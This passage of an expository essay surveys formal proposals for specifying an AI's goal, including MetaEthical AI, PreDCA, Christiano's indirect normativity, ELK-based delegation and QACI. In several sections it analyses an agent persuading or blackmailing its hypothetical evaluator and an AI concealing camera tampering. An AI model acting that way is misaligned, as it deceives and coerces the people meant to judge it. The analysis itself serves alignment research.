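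The compromise also depends on how finely the model divides outcomes, because this affects the distances between people's rankings. Suppose we choose the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one disagreement each time a person puts a pair of outcomes in the opposite order. If three people rank three outcomes as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each of these rankings has four disagreements, so they tie. If the model instead splits C into two outcomes that everyone considers equally good, B, C, A has six disagreements and the other two have seven, so B, C, A wins, although nobody's values have changed.

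Ku's first version assumes that the ontology is given, either by an oracle or by the AI's own model of the world. MetaEthical AI therefore defines its terms well, but leaves whoever supplies the model to keep the goal well defined if the model's physics changes.

### What the code settles

Ku wrote automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, and expects the remaining bugs to be fairly minor. Code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. The only uncomputable part Ku knows of is Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output), which a finite approximation could replace. Ku writes that the computation needed for the rest "may be super-duper exponentially exponential".

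This makes MetaEthical AI an unusually complete specification of a moral goal. But tests can only show that a procedure does what its author intended, and the hardest questions are about those intentions. The code takes the physics, the brains and the choice of people as given. Ku describes the work as a scaffold in which others could replace one philosophical theory with another, and takes no position on what people's higher-order preferences are.

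### How PreDCA identifies a goal

Kosoy builds PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) on infra-Bayesian physicalism. In this framework, as Kosoy and Appel describe it, a hypothesis about physics determines which programs the universe runs. People are among those programs, so nobody has to give the AI a set of brains.

To find out whether a program is an agent and what it wants, Kosoy compares its policy G* with policies π drawn at random from a fixed distribution ξ. For a candidate utility function U, let

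p(U) = Pr[π does at least as well as G* according to U].

The program's intelligence relative to U is g = −log₂ p(U), so it has about 20 bits of intelligence if only one random policy in a million does as well. If K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, then U gets a weight of

2^(−K(U)) / p(U) = 2^(g − K(U)).

A goal therefore gets a high weight if it is simple and the program is unusually good at achieving it. Suppose "keep Nora warm" takes 200 bits to describe, and only one random policy in 2^300 keeps her as warm as this program does. The goal's weight is then 2^100.

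In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of her research programme, Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. The formula suggests why. Suppose ξ gives each policy a probability that halves with every extra bit of its description. The goal "do exactly what this program does" takes about as many bits to describe as the program's policy, so the two terms in the exponent roughly cancel and the weight is near 1. "Keep Nora warm" has a much larger weight. Giving a rock the goal of being a rock doesn't produce a large weight, because doing nothing is a simple policy that ξ already makes likely.

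However, the same cancellation can give very capable agents a low score. A short program could pursue U very well by searching every possible plan for an enormous time. Its policy would take hardly more bits to describe than U, so g − K(U) would be small. When a reader raised this problem in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy agreed that a measure without limits on computing is only a toy model, and said that a realistic one must account for the computation required.

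Like Oesterheld's formula, Kosoy's assumes that agents are roughly competent. Almost every random policy keeps Nora as cold as this program does, so the goal "keep Nora cold" has a weight of about 2^−200. The formula would therefore assign the wrong goal to someone who tries to keep her cold but always fails.

### From precursors to the user

The AI has many hypotheses about the universe and applies the following steps to each.

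1. Find the AI's *precursors*. An agent H is a precursor if H has some policy such that, had H followed it, the AI's code would never have run. A programmer who could have refused to write the code qualifies.
2. Classify the precursors. People are benign, while animals and earlier machines in the AI's ordinary past are irrelevant. Some hypotheses place the AI in a simulation whose makers want to control its actions, and the classifier should mark those makers as malign.
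3. Discard every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.
4. Combine the utility functions of the human precursors, and help them achieve the result.

The AI can't achieve its goal by creating an easily satisfied being and serving it, because a being that exists only as a result of the AI's choices is by definition not a precursor. Changing people's desires doesn't help the AI either, since its goal depends on the programs that were running before the AI existed.

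But being able to prevent a machine has little to do with moral standing. Nora's sealed station sends nothing out, so she could not have stopped the AI and isn't a precursor. The hens are excluded for the same reason, and even a hen that walked across the programmer's keyboard would be "irrelevant". Nora and the hens must rely on people in the AI's past to care about them. That may be enough if those people are kind, but it makes moral standing depend on who lived near the project.

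The definition also has a technical gap when a hypothesis already implies that H built the AI. "H refused to build it" then contradicts the hypothesis, and the theory doesn't define what would have followed. Kosoy suggests also examining vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave H's choice open. Her main concerns include possible holes in this definition and the classifier, for which she had no concrete plan. The AI might use the intelligence measure, estimates of computing power and a rough model of the human brain, but a good classifier requires knowledge from outside computer science.

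Kosoy later proposed that the AI serve only the user instead of every human precursor. If the AI acted at random for a moment, its actions would affect what nearby agents observe next, and those agents' actions would in turn affect what the AI observes. The user is roughly the precursor with the fastest and tightest such feedback loop, since someone at the screen can see every symbol the AI prints.

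Different hypotheses may yield different users or values, so the AI must combine its results across hypotheses. Kosoy considers normalising the utility functions, which brings back the problem of a common scale, or using a vote on the AI's policy, with each hypothesis weighted in proportion to its prior probability.

She also hopes that a theorem will make the classifier unnecessary. Two agents that share a universe, each see what the other sees, and start with similar priors might converge on compatible beliefs. Any simulation hypothesis that convinced the AI should then also convince the user, and would still identify the same user. However, nobody has proved the theorem, and if it also requires the agents to have similar utility functions, the argument may be circular.

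PreDCA handles changes in physics better than MetaEthical AI does, because its utility functions range over programs rather than atoms. But it inherits the restrictions of the underlying theory, whose original version did not allow a preference against running a program. PreDCA is also less completely specified than MetaEthical AI, because its classifier isn't defined precisely enough to write as code.

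### Physicalist superimitation

By 2023, Kosoy had renamed PreDCA *physicalist superimitation*. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as a hypothesised protocol, still based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, for reliably learning the user's values and acting on them. It also connects the protocol with a theory of *metacognitive agents*, which can act on the outside world and also run programs and learn from the outputs. Kosoy speculates that the theory might also model conscious human reasoning. Such a model could help to extract values, because people often choose badly when they haven't had time to think.

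The survey also contained a conjecture about when behaviour determines a unique utility function. A reader showed that it was false as stated, and Kosoy conceded the point. One can take the true utility function and change its values only after an action that the optimal agent never takes. The agent's behaviour is still optimal under the changed function, so observing it can't distinguish the two functions.

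This gap could be serious for a moral goal. Suppose the user would never switch off Nora's heating. The user would behave the same way whether she considered a frozen Nora slightly worse than a warm one or a thousand times worse. But the difference matters when an AI must choose between a small certain loss and a 1% chance of freezing Nora. Observing the user's choices between gambles would help, but she may never face the relevant ones.

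Marcus Ogren, Kosoy's husband, values physicalist superimitation mainly as a proof of concept. His best guess is that, given enough time, some variant could lead to a provably aligned AI, perhaps with assumptions about human psychology. Critics of extraction find those assumptions the hardest part to accept.

Kosoy has more recently called her approach *computational superimitation*. She hopes that someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI based on it or a successor, but only once the theory is much more developed. She wants to reduce its assumptions to a simple core, connect them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and test them on scaled-down models. Even then, she would go ahead only if it were infeasible to wait for stronger validation because other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

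### A wrong answer that looks right

Suppose two extraction procedures are applied to a man who smokes. One infers that he enjoys smoking and wants to continue, and the other that he is addicted and wants to stop. Both correctly predict that he will smoke the next morning, but at least one is wrong about what he wants.

The researcher Jessica Taylor objected to an early version of Kosoy's plan because nothing would signal a mistake in the extracted values. The designers would therefore have to get cognitive science, decision theory and the prior right at the first attempt. Predictions of what people will do in the near future are much easier to correct, since anyone can compare them with what people then do. This is an argument for schemes such as QACI, which asks a person for an answer instead of extracting her values.

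Asking the smoker whether he wants to quit would help, but he may say yes because he thinks he ought to. Deciding how far to believe him again requires a model of how his words relate to his wishes.

Kosoy thinks the AI could do the psychology itself. She imagines a cooperative alien species with its own values and biases. If thousands of brilliant people studied the aliens for generations, they would probably come to understand what the aliens valued. Solomonoff found a mathematical form for discovering physical laws, so there may be one for discovering values too. The designer could put that form into the definition of the goal without knowing any psychology.

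The example makes it plausible that values can be discovered, but it doesn't solve Taylor's problem. The human researchers could tell the aliens their conclusions and listen to the objections. A powerful agent with a fixed definition might treat the same objections as further evidence about the aliens and interpret them by the same faulty rules. Kosoy lists a similar weakness, which is that once the AI is confident it has identified its precursors correctly, it defers to them only as much as the extracted utility function requires.

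Kosoy has also suggested having a mathematical oracle compare simple, formally described scenarios, so that people could check whether the utility function ranks them sensibly. This is probably the best test available before anyone switches on the agent. She accepts that it works only for simple scenarios, though, and a strong optimiser would look for complicated worlds that nobody had checked.

### Telling mistakes from preferences

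One way to identify a mistake is to see whether it goes away when the person has time to think. In Kosoy's example, an agent is 90% confident that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine. It takes the homeopathic pill if it has to choose immediately, but if it has time to study the evidence, it takes whichever pill the evidence favours. The goal "get well", together with a mistaken belief, explains both choices, while the goal "take homeopathic pills" explains only the hasty one. The extracted utility function therefore favours conventional medicine.

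*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* generalises this idea. Kosoy is not convinced that irrational behaviour shows people have no utility function, partly because people usually change their behaviour once they learn it was irrational. She would attribute such behaviour to limited information or computing power, to errors that enough thought would correct, or to noise. This explains the homeopathic pill well but the smoker less well, since he has known for years that smoking is bad for him. Ku's use of higher-order preferences explains the smoker better, provided that the program can distinguish a real wish to quit from a habit of saying so.

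Christiano objects to the underlying assumption that a person is an imperfect maximiser of some fixed utility function. He doesn't think any function that scores states of affairs by how much he likes them represents his own behaviour well. A person may consist of several interacting processes with different preferences. Her preferences may change over time, depend on the available options, or conflict with her preferences about preferences, so that what she ends up preferring depends on the order in which she thinks about things. Christiano expects the truth to be messier than any of these models.

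Christiano asks what the method would extract from a committee. Kosoy answers that if the members cooperate so well that none could be made better off without making another worse off, their joint policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, and in a complex enough situation one could roughly infer the weights from their behaviour. But real committees rarely cooperate that well. Christiano argues that to find the compromise they would have reached, one would have to work out how they would reflect and then follow that reflection, which is his own approach.

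Kosoy replies that a good method would do this implicitly, because most of the information comes from situations in which people deliberate at length. The disagreement is then about whether long deliberation reveals one set of values or helps create it. If deliberation helps create the values, the extracted function depends on which deliberations the method considers, and the designer still has to specify those.

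A reader commenting on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* goes further and says that human preferences exist in our models of people, as part of a story we tell to make sense of them. The reader suggests that an AI should work out people's values at the same time as a way of modelling the world, instead of finding the values first and fitting them in later. Ku answers that physical states really are beliefs and preferences when they play the right role in a brain. A practical AI could still use rough models and ordinary data about people, but it needs an accurate concept of what it is approximating. Ku's answer doesn't show that charity and compression choose the right story when several fit the same brain.

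### Moral views and social setting

Even a perfect reading of a brain might reveal little that deserves to be called the person's values. People's moral views often seem to depend less on stable fundamental norms than on their surroundings, especially what earns them status. Some people belong to groups where showing loyalty means refusing to reconsider, and they may sincerely want to protect their present views from further reflection.

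Ku agrees that moral views don't follow closely from correct reasoning about fundamental norms, but doesn't regard this as a problem for MetaEthical AI. Both reasoning and status-seeking shape people's views, and the program gives most weight to the continuations in which reasoning shapes them. Someone's conscious wants matter little unless they meet the standards she implicitly relies on when she reflects. Ku thinks the objection is worse for Christiano's indirect normativity, which simulates the entire person, so her biases also affect the deliberation. Simulated people might stagnate, slowly go mad in their strange surroundings, or turn into different people whose values no longer resemble the originals'.

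The reply works for someone whose prejudice conflicts with her own standards, such as a judge who believes in equal treatment but favours her friends. It doesn't help if social pressure also shaped the standards. Suppose a man's deepest criterion for a good moral view is that his community has always held it. By that criterion, refusing to reconsider is correct reasoning, and the program would preserve his views. Calling his criterion a distortion would require a standard from outside his brain, which Ku's definition doesn't provide.

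Ku would add safeguards to the program against errors in the theory itself. The AI could check whether the theory of ethics in its code matches what people mean by "ought", show its reasoning, and demonstrate its abilities on unrelated philosophical problems. Ideally the theory could also correct itself, so that an adequate first version eventually led to the right one, but nobody has yet specified such a theory.

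Ku doesn't believe in norms that bind every possible agent, but expects human norms to overlap considerably because humans share an evolutionary history. The less they overlap, the more the resulting goal depends on whose brains the designer chose.

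## Defining the goal as the result of a hypothetical deliberation

Ku's and Kosoy's schemes have to interpret a brain to determine what its owner values, and a wrong interpretation might look just like a right one. A designer can avoid this problem by leaving the interpretation to the person and defining the goal as whatever she would conclude if she could think about it for a very long time in good conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. The definition still includes the person's brain, but only as something that turns questions into answers, so nobody has to identify which of its states are preferences.

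### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described the idea informally before it was formalized. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his *volition* is for B, because he would have asked for B if he had known. Finding someone's volition can take more than correcting one fact. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and this hope would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

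The proposal extends this to all humankind. An AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. It would act only where these wishes agree. Agreement would not be decided by majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. If people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

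This leaves some terms undefined. Yudkowsky calls the central step, in which the AI turns knowledge of Fred's brain into Fred's volition, "something complicated". He also points out that calling a procedure volition extrapolation doesn't make it so, since someone could give that name to a program that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and decodes the waving of its leaves.

### Christiano's construction

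Christiano's 2012 formalization replaces the complicated step with a process that has an exact mathematical description. He proposed this partly because he thought people under threat of catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding death and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. He did not recommend running an AI with the resulting goal, but a precise definition would at least let people make precise objections.

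The construction has three steps.

1. Record a large amount of data from one person's brain, and define H as the model that best explains the data. The definition includes a search through all possible models, which nobody has to carry out. H then determines how the brain would respond to any input, including inputs that never occurred during the recording.
2. Define T, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, would do. So would an exact specification of the programming language Python running without limits.
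3. Connect H to T, so that the simulated person can write programs and read their results. The process ends when it outputs a number between 0 and 1, and that number is the utility U.

Suppose the person, Ada, finds herself at a terminal where any program she writes that eventually halts appears to finish at once. She can build a pleasant house, simulate colleagues, and spend what feels like thousands of years thinking about ethics. All of this is only what would follow from the definitions of H and T, and none of it actually happens.

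U has a value only if the process ends, and Ada might accidentally start a program that never does. T could interrupt every program after a million years, but she may need to run longer ones, so Christiano doesn't want a fixed limit on all programs. He also thinks that a complete safeguard would run into unresolvable problems of self-reference. One reader suggested giving T an instruction that reports whether any given program halts. This would protect Ada from endless loops, but it would also take the definition further from anything computable. A designer could instead stipulate that U is 0 if the process never produces a number. U would then always have a value, but if Ada got stuck, that value would be 0 whatever the agent did.

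### Why the output is a single number

U has no input. Ada and her colleagues produce one number, and the agent tries to make it as high as possible. The number is the fixed result of a calculation, but it can still depend on what the agent does, because the agent's program is a mathematical object that Ada can study. With unlimited computing power, she could go through the histories of all universes that short programs generate, find those that contain the agent, and see what it does there. She would then output a high number if it behaves well and a low one if it doesn't.

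The situation resembles Newcomb's problem, with Ada as the predictor. An agent that reasons like someone who takes both boxes will think that U is already settled and see no reason to prefer one act to another. The construction therefore needs an agent that considers what U would be if its own program led to each possible act. Updateless decision theory, which treats a choice as settling what one's program outputs wherever it runs, is meant to describe such an agent. Christiano had doubts about whether particular versions of it would make the right inferences. The agent would have to draw conclusions about U by assuming that its surroundings are a draw from the universal prior, a step he called sketchy.

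Using a single number avoids having to decide in advance what the utility function ranges over. Ada can work out whether atoms, computations or something else should matter, and a discovery in physics doesn't make the goal meaningless, as it did the diamond goal. She can also use the number to encourage the agent to replace itself with a different kind of machine.

But a self-contained calculation makes no observations, so one reader doubted that it could contain an adequate picture of the world. Ada can't look outside the calculation to check which universe is ours. At best, she can rate the agent's behaviour in every universe where its program runs and average the ratings, using weights that she also has to choose.

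Christiano later described a version that keeps a function but delegates just as much. In the Arbital essay on indirect decision theory, he defines U′(a) as how good he would judge the action a to be after an idealised process of reflection. The agent takes the action with the highest expected U′. The deliberation must also settle which decision theory is correct and how to assign probabilities to worlds. Christiano suspects that actions are easier to judge than worlds, which are so vast that evaluating them might require him to become a very different person. The deliberators only need to understand an action's consequences as well as the agent does, because a benefit the agent can't foresee can't influence its choice.

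### Handing over the moral questions

Suppose the agent must decide whether to heat Nora's room or the henhouse, but doesn't know what Ada would conclude about hens. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Ada's conclusion | Agent's credence | U if it heats the henhouse | U if it heats Nora's room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens count as much as people | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hens hardly count | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

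Heating the henhouse has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, against 0.2 for heating Nora's room, so the agent heats the henhouse. If evidence then lowers its credence in the first conclusion to 0.1, the expected utility of heating the henhouse falls to 0.18 and the agent heats Nora's room instead. Any evidence about how careful people change their minds about animals is therefore relevant to the agent's goal.

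Both rows use the same scale because the same process produces all four numbers, so the agent never has to compare two moral theories that lack a common unit. Ada still has to, and if there is no correct exchange rate between them, she will have to make one up. The 0-to-1 limit at least rules out infinite values.

A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* prefers Christiano's design to Ku's because it is more agnostic about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Ku's program contains a metaethical theory, while Ada can consider several and reject them all. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that, because the agent maximises a number, the design still presupposes consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends only on its results. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Ada sees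 what the agent does as well as the results. If she decided that lying is always wrong, she could output 0 whenever the agent lies. But she can't stop the agent from treating her verdict as something to maximise, except by rewarding it for becoming a different kind of agent.

### Reasoning about a process that nobody runs

The agent can act on an estimate of the number, just as one can estimate how many primes lie below an enormous bound without counting them. It does not need the impossibly large computer that an exact calculation would require, so an AI that began with weak hardware could hold this goal from the start.

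Christiano's example is torture. We can be fairly confident, without simulating Ada, that she would give a low number to an agent that tortured people. If the agent can follow any reasoning that we can follow, it can reach the same conclusion. It doesn't need to understand every detail of U, but it has to realise that the definition describes, roughly, a person trying to work out what should happen. It could then rely on what people already know about one another, or ask them.

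This gives the construction a good chance of passing the fourth test, whether an agent can form justified estimates, but only if the agent already knows a lot about people. An agent with only the formulas and the brain data might never recognise that they describe a person, and even if it eventually did, it could do a great deal of harm first. Being able to estimate the answer in easy cases like torture also doesn't show that the agent could do so in hard ones. For example, thoughtful people disagree about the moral status of hens, and few would claim to know what people would conclude after a thousand years of study.

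Some critics doubted that the construction achieved anything. One called it superficial to solve a problem by imagining many simulated people who solve it, and thought researchers should directly study the human decision process and how to idealise it. A supporter replied that a direct approach would be welcome if anyone had one, but that only the indirect problem seemed tractable. The critic is right that the definition contains no theory of value. That is a weakness for anyone trying to learn about ethics, but it matters less if the aim is to give a machine a goal before people have finished working ethics out.

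### Errors in the model of the brain

If H differs from Ada, the goal depends on the reflections of someone who never existed. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that every simplification in the model becomes an assumption about ethics. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, so perhaps the model should leave it out. But the capacity for hunger may be part of why people sympathise with others who suffer. One could include hunger and let the simulated person make decisions only after a meal, but this is also a choice about how moral thinking ought to work.

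Deriving H from recorded data means that nobody has to choose which features of Ada to leave out, but a search that favours simple models may still omit some. The human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each takes ten bits to describe, a complete model of Ada needs about 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. A model that combined a generic human brain with a few of Ada's habits would be far shorter, and the search would select it unless the recordings contradicted it in enough detail. The model would then fill in anything about her character that the recordings didn't capture with whatever was shortest to describe.

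The process can correct some errors by itself. Ada can use T to recover facts she has forgotten, or to simulate whole worlds like Earth and find wiser people there to consult. But she will repair only the faults she notices and regrets. For example, if the model had lost some of Ada's sympathy for other people, it might also have lost the wish to get it back.

Even if the model is accurate, the person it models may not be good enough for the task. One early reader suggested that a village fool would fail, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. No experiment can answer this, because it would require someone to spend a thousand years alone with an unlimited computer.

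### Madness and drifting values

Another reader imagined being kidnapped, locked in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure someone of cancer. He might become mentally ill after the first ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Ku has a similar worry about simulated people in strange surroundings.

Christiano answers that Ada wouldn't be in a bare box. She would probably begin by making her surroundings extremely pleasant, and then create a community out of copies of herself, simulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds. This deals with loneliness but brings other dangers. Because Ada has complete control of her environment, she could make herself an attractive companion, then more entertainments, and put off the question forever. Building a community would also be very hard, since she would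 have to simulate people she has no recordings of, organise them, and keep everyone's values intact, including her own, before she had any help.

Some changes in Ada's values would be hard to classify as drift or progress. Christiano points out that Ada would realise early on that she is in a hypothetical situation, and says that his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change in her place. If she decided that such people matter, she might refuse to simulate worlds full of suffering, even to find the agent's universe. If her values turned out to be largely selfish, she might use U to make the agent serve her and her simulated friends instead of anyone outside. The reader who raised this possibility thought it also affected other kinds of indirect normativity.

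Searching through possible worlds might also endanger the searcher. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an essay partly inspired by Christiano's construction, observes that some possible futures are terrible but satisfy every criterion the searcher uses. An unconstrained search through all futures would eventually find them, and anyone who inspected them would be drawn in. Ada could partly protect herself by having her programs return short answers about each world instead of inspecting it herself, but the programs would detect only the faults she had thought to ask about.

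### How much the starting conditions decide

Suppose Ada begins one version of the process by making ten copies of herself and another by simulating a library. Small differences like this affect what she reads, whom she talks to and which further changes she makes to herself, so the two versions might end with very different numbers. U would still be well defined, because the definition fixes one starting point. But if a slightly different starting point would have led to the opposite verdict on hens, it is hard to see why the agent should defer to the verdict from this one.

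*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the construction replaces the question "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?", about which people have far worse intuitions. In Christiano's version the deliberators decide for themselves when to stop, but the designer still chooses the person and her instructions. The essay also considers the reply that, if the true utility function is prominent enough, almost everyone who thinks for long enough might find it, whatever their starting point. It calls this possible but too uncertain to bet the future on, and favours Yudkowsky's scheme, which at least consults everyone.

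A designer could include many hypothetical deliberators in the definition and average the numbers they produce. This would reduce the influence of an accident in any one deliberation, but people from the same culture might share mistakes that averaging would not remove. How much weight to give each deliberator is also a moral choice.

There may be no idealised standard that settles what a person should value. *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that something is valuable for a person just because she would value it under ideal conditions, and concludes that one's hypothetical selves can't settle what to value "unless you choose to let them". Someone who learned that her idealised self had become indifferent to her children could reasonably reject that self's advice. A fixed goal doesn't allow for such a rejection, because the designer gives the hypothetical Ada her authority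 once, before anyone knows what she would conclude.

### The agent inside the deliberation

Ada rates the agent by studying its program, so the program can affect her. Suppose that, wherever Ada runs it, the agent produces an extremely persuasive message addressed to her. If the message convinces her to output 1, the agent gets the highest utility without doing anything good in our world. One reader thought this was a strong argument against all forms of indirect normativity, whatever the deliberators are supposed to output.

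The usual reply is that Ada shouldn't run the agent until she can do so safely, just as with any other dangerous AI. The process receives no messages from outside, so the agent can reach her only if she simulates it. The agent should be able to influence the number, since that is how she rewards it, but not the people who decide how to set the number. Ada could therefore choose her rating rule first and let a simple program apply it. Christiano thinks this separation is sensible at first, but he expects the deliberators to let the agent in once they are powerful enough, because that is how they control it. This depends on Ada correctly judging when she is powerful enough.

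Another reader described the construction as a trade. The agent cares only about a number in a hypothetical world, and that number is all Ada controls. She can give the agent the number it wants in exchange for what she wants in our world, which the agent controls. But parties to a trade can also make threats, and *An argument against indirect normativity* mentions an objection of this kind that Christiano agreed was serious. The post omits the details because its forum had banned discussion of the thought experiment behind the objection, Roko's basilisk, in which a future AI punishes people who imagined it but didn't help to create it.

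Suppose the agent can get 0.9 by helping people, but its program instead freezes everyone unless U is 1. If Ada gives in to this threat, the agent gets 1 and has no further reason to help anyone. If her policy is to give 0 to any agent that makes such a threat, the agent loses the 0.9 it could have had by helping. An agent that understood this would never make the threat, so Ada needs to commit firmly to this policy before she looks at the agent.

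A reply to the post says that blackmail can subvert many kinds of AI, with or without indirect normativity, and that nobody yet knew how to describe an agent immune to it. Another commenter doubts that blackmail differs from ordinary bargaining against a stronger opponent. He thinks the deliberators should avoid all bargaining until they understand it, and that they could notice any problem we can notice now. That is a fair answer if Ada recognises the danger before she first simulates something clever. The definition's only safeguard is that her designers can warn her.

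### Delegating to tomorrow's self

Christiano returned to the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. The report's definition replaces Ada and her unlimited computer with people living in the real world. The report is mainly about the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). In its running example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the cameras will show. The AI may know that a thief has tampered with a camera, even though the picture still shows a diamond. Training the AI to answer questions may not reveal the tampering, because an AI that reports what a person would believe after seeing the picture can score as well in training as one that reports the truth.

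*How is ARC planning to use ELK* reproduces the part of the report that defines a utility function on the assumption that ELK is solved. Even then, asking the AI how good an action's consequences are wouldn't work. The hope is only for honest answers to unambiguous questions that people can understand, and judging the distant future may require concepts nobody has yet. For example, people might not know how to tell whether an alien form of life is morally valuable. The definition therefore relies on delegating such judgments.

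1. A person uses the AI's answers to judge what would happen to her over the next 24 hours.
2. She also uses them to compare the people she might become, and picks those she would most trust to decide for her. By default she delegates to herself in the near future, but she can choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks the other person is wiser.
3. Her delegates choose their own delegates in the same way, and so on many times.
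4. The later delegates gradually come to understand things that she doesn't, including the long-term consequences of what the AI does today. Their opinions define how good today's actions are.

The definition builds a difficult judgement out of many easy ones. For example, people who can't say how much a hen's suffering matters may still be able to tell whether they will be safe, well informed and free from manipulation tomorrow.

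When asked why he changed the definition, Christiano gave several reasons. An AI capable of acquiring power might not be able to reason about the abstract 2012 definition, but it would have to be good at predicting people and the future. The hypothetical people in the 2012 version were also very unlike real ones, so they might reach bad or at least different conclusions. In the new version, everyone involved would ideally be indistinguishable from the people who go on to live in the world the AI creates, so no one could infer that she was only part of a calculation. The new definition also uses only the sort of answers that a realistic solution to ELK might provide, which excludes mathematical facts too complex for people to derive.

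The 2021 definition gives a value that is easier to estimate, but it has less claim to being well defined because it depends on what a trained AI would answer and on the futures that AI happens to consider. It therefore determines a value only once someone has built that AI, whereas H and T are mathematical objects and fix U even if no AI ever exists.

Small errors can also accumulate along the chain. A century of daily delegation has about 36,500 steps. If each step independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of permanently losing something important, the chance of getting through the century without such a loss is about 2.6%. If the chance per step is one in a million, it is about 96%. Later delegates might repair some losses, but only if they still consider them losses.

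One critic asked how anyone would get an opinion about today's decision from a future person who is busy with her own life. Copying her into a simulation and explaining the situation would recreate the strange circumstances of the 2012 version. Christiano would ask her only what she wants from her own future. If the AI couldn't provide it, that would count against the earlier choices that led there. But if she has become wiser and now sees that something in her past was wrong, reporting this would count against the history that produced her, so she may prefer to keep quiet. Christiano agreed that the strong form of the idea probably can't work for this reason. He added that many other ways of defining values have a worse version of this problem, because overseers may rate their own world above all the alternatives.

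The chain also needs a solution to ELK, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) argues that none is possible. According to the paper, the difficulty lies in questions about latent variables, the features of an environment that the person asking can't see. The result depends on assumptions that a practical system might not satisfy. But the chain can't avoid questions about hidden features, because each person has to find out whether something will have deceived her successor. The 2012 construction doesn't have this weakness, since it never requires the agent to answer honestly. Nobody appears to have published a detailed assessment of that construction in 2025 or 2026.

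ARC's plans for ELK were more modest than either definition. It hoped to train AI systems to propose actions that people like, and to use ELK to get the information people need to judge those actions. In a reply on *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, someone working on the approach says that it isn't a substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect and what they value. Every proposal this person had seen for replacing normal moral deliberation with AI had seemed "really bad". On this view, an AI should give people time and safety to work out what they want while keeping their options open. To do that, it needs to know much less about ethics than Ada would have to discover.

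## Defining the goal through an answer located in the physical world

Christiano's construction needs a model of Ada's brain, and an inaccurate model would put a different person in charge. QACI (*question-answer counterfactual interval*), a scheme by Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, doesn't need this model. It picks out two files on Ada's computer, one with a question and one with her answer, and relies on the laws of physics to determine everything that happens between them, including what Ada does. QACI is pronounced "quashy" (Orthogonal, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*).

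Shortly before the AI's launch, a computer fills a file with several gigabytes of random data, and Ada opens it. The file contains only noise, so she has nothing to answer. If it contained a readable question, she would think about it for roughly a week and save her answer in a second file. The AI's goal depends on what she would have written if the first file had held the words "return a good scoring of actions". Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* takes the idea of relying on a user in the AI's past from Kosoy's PreDCA. The AI can't pressure or deceive someone who answers before it exists.

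### The case for a formal goal

Leake founded Orthogonal, a small research organisation, to work on plans of this kind. Orthogonal divides the problem into two tasks. The first is to write a formal goal that would lead to good worlds if an AI pursued it, and Orthogonal's best candidate is QACI. The second is to build an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it.

carado (2023), in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, wants the goal in mathematics because an AI's concepts change as it learns, and a goal stated in them could lose its meaning as the diamond goal did. (carado is Leake's online name.) A crude AI may not grasp what a formula amounts to, but its guesses should improve as it becomes more capable, while the formula stays the same.

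In response to the objection that nobody could ever calculate QACI, *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) argues, much as Christiano did, that the AI doesn't have to run the formula. It claims that any AI that keeps improving itself will learn what humans value as part of understanding the world, so the goal only has to single those values out. It also warns that if the formula singles out something else, a capable AI will realise this and maximise that instead.

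### Constrained mass

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, build the formula from weighted sums. A *distribution* over a set gives each element a number from 0 to 1, its mass, and the masses add up to at most 1. A total below 1 is informative. For example, if the ways of finding a file in some world have a total mass of only 0.001, the file is hard to find there.

Their main tool is the *constrained mass* of a quantity V:

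M[V] = Σ X₁(x₁) × … × Xₙ(xₙ) × V, summed over all values that satisfy the stated constraints.

The result is a sum over every combination of values that satisfies the constraints, where each term is V multiplied by the masses of the values that produced it. In Leake and Persson's example, x can be 1, 2 or 3, with masses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The function f is either the minimum or the maximum, with mass 0.5 each. The constraint is that x must be odd, and V is f(x, 2).

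| x | f | Mass | f(x, 2) | Mass × f(x, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smaller | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Smaller | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Larger | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
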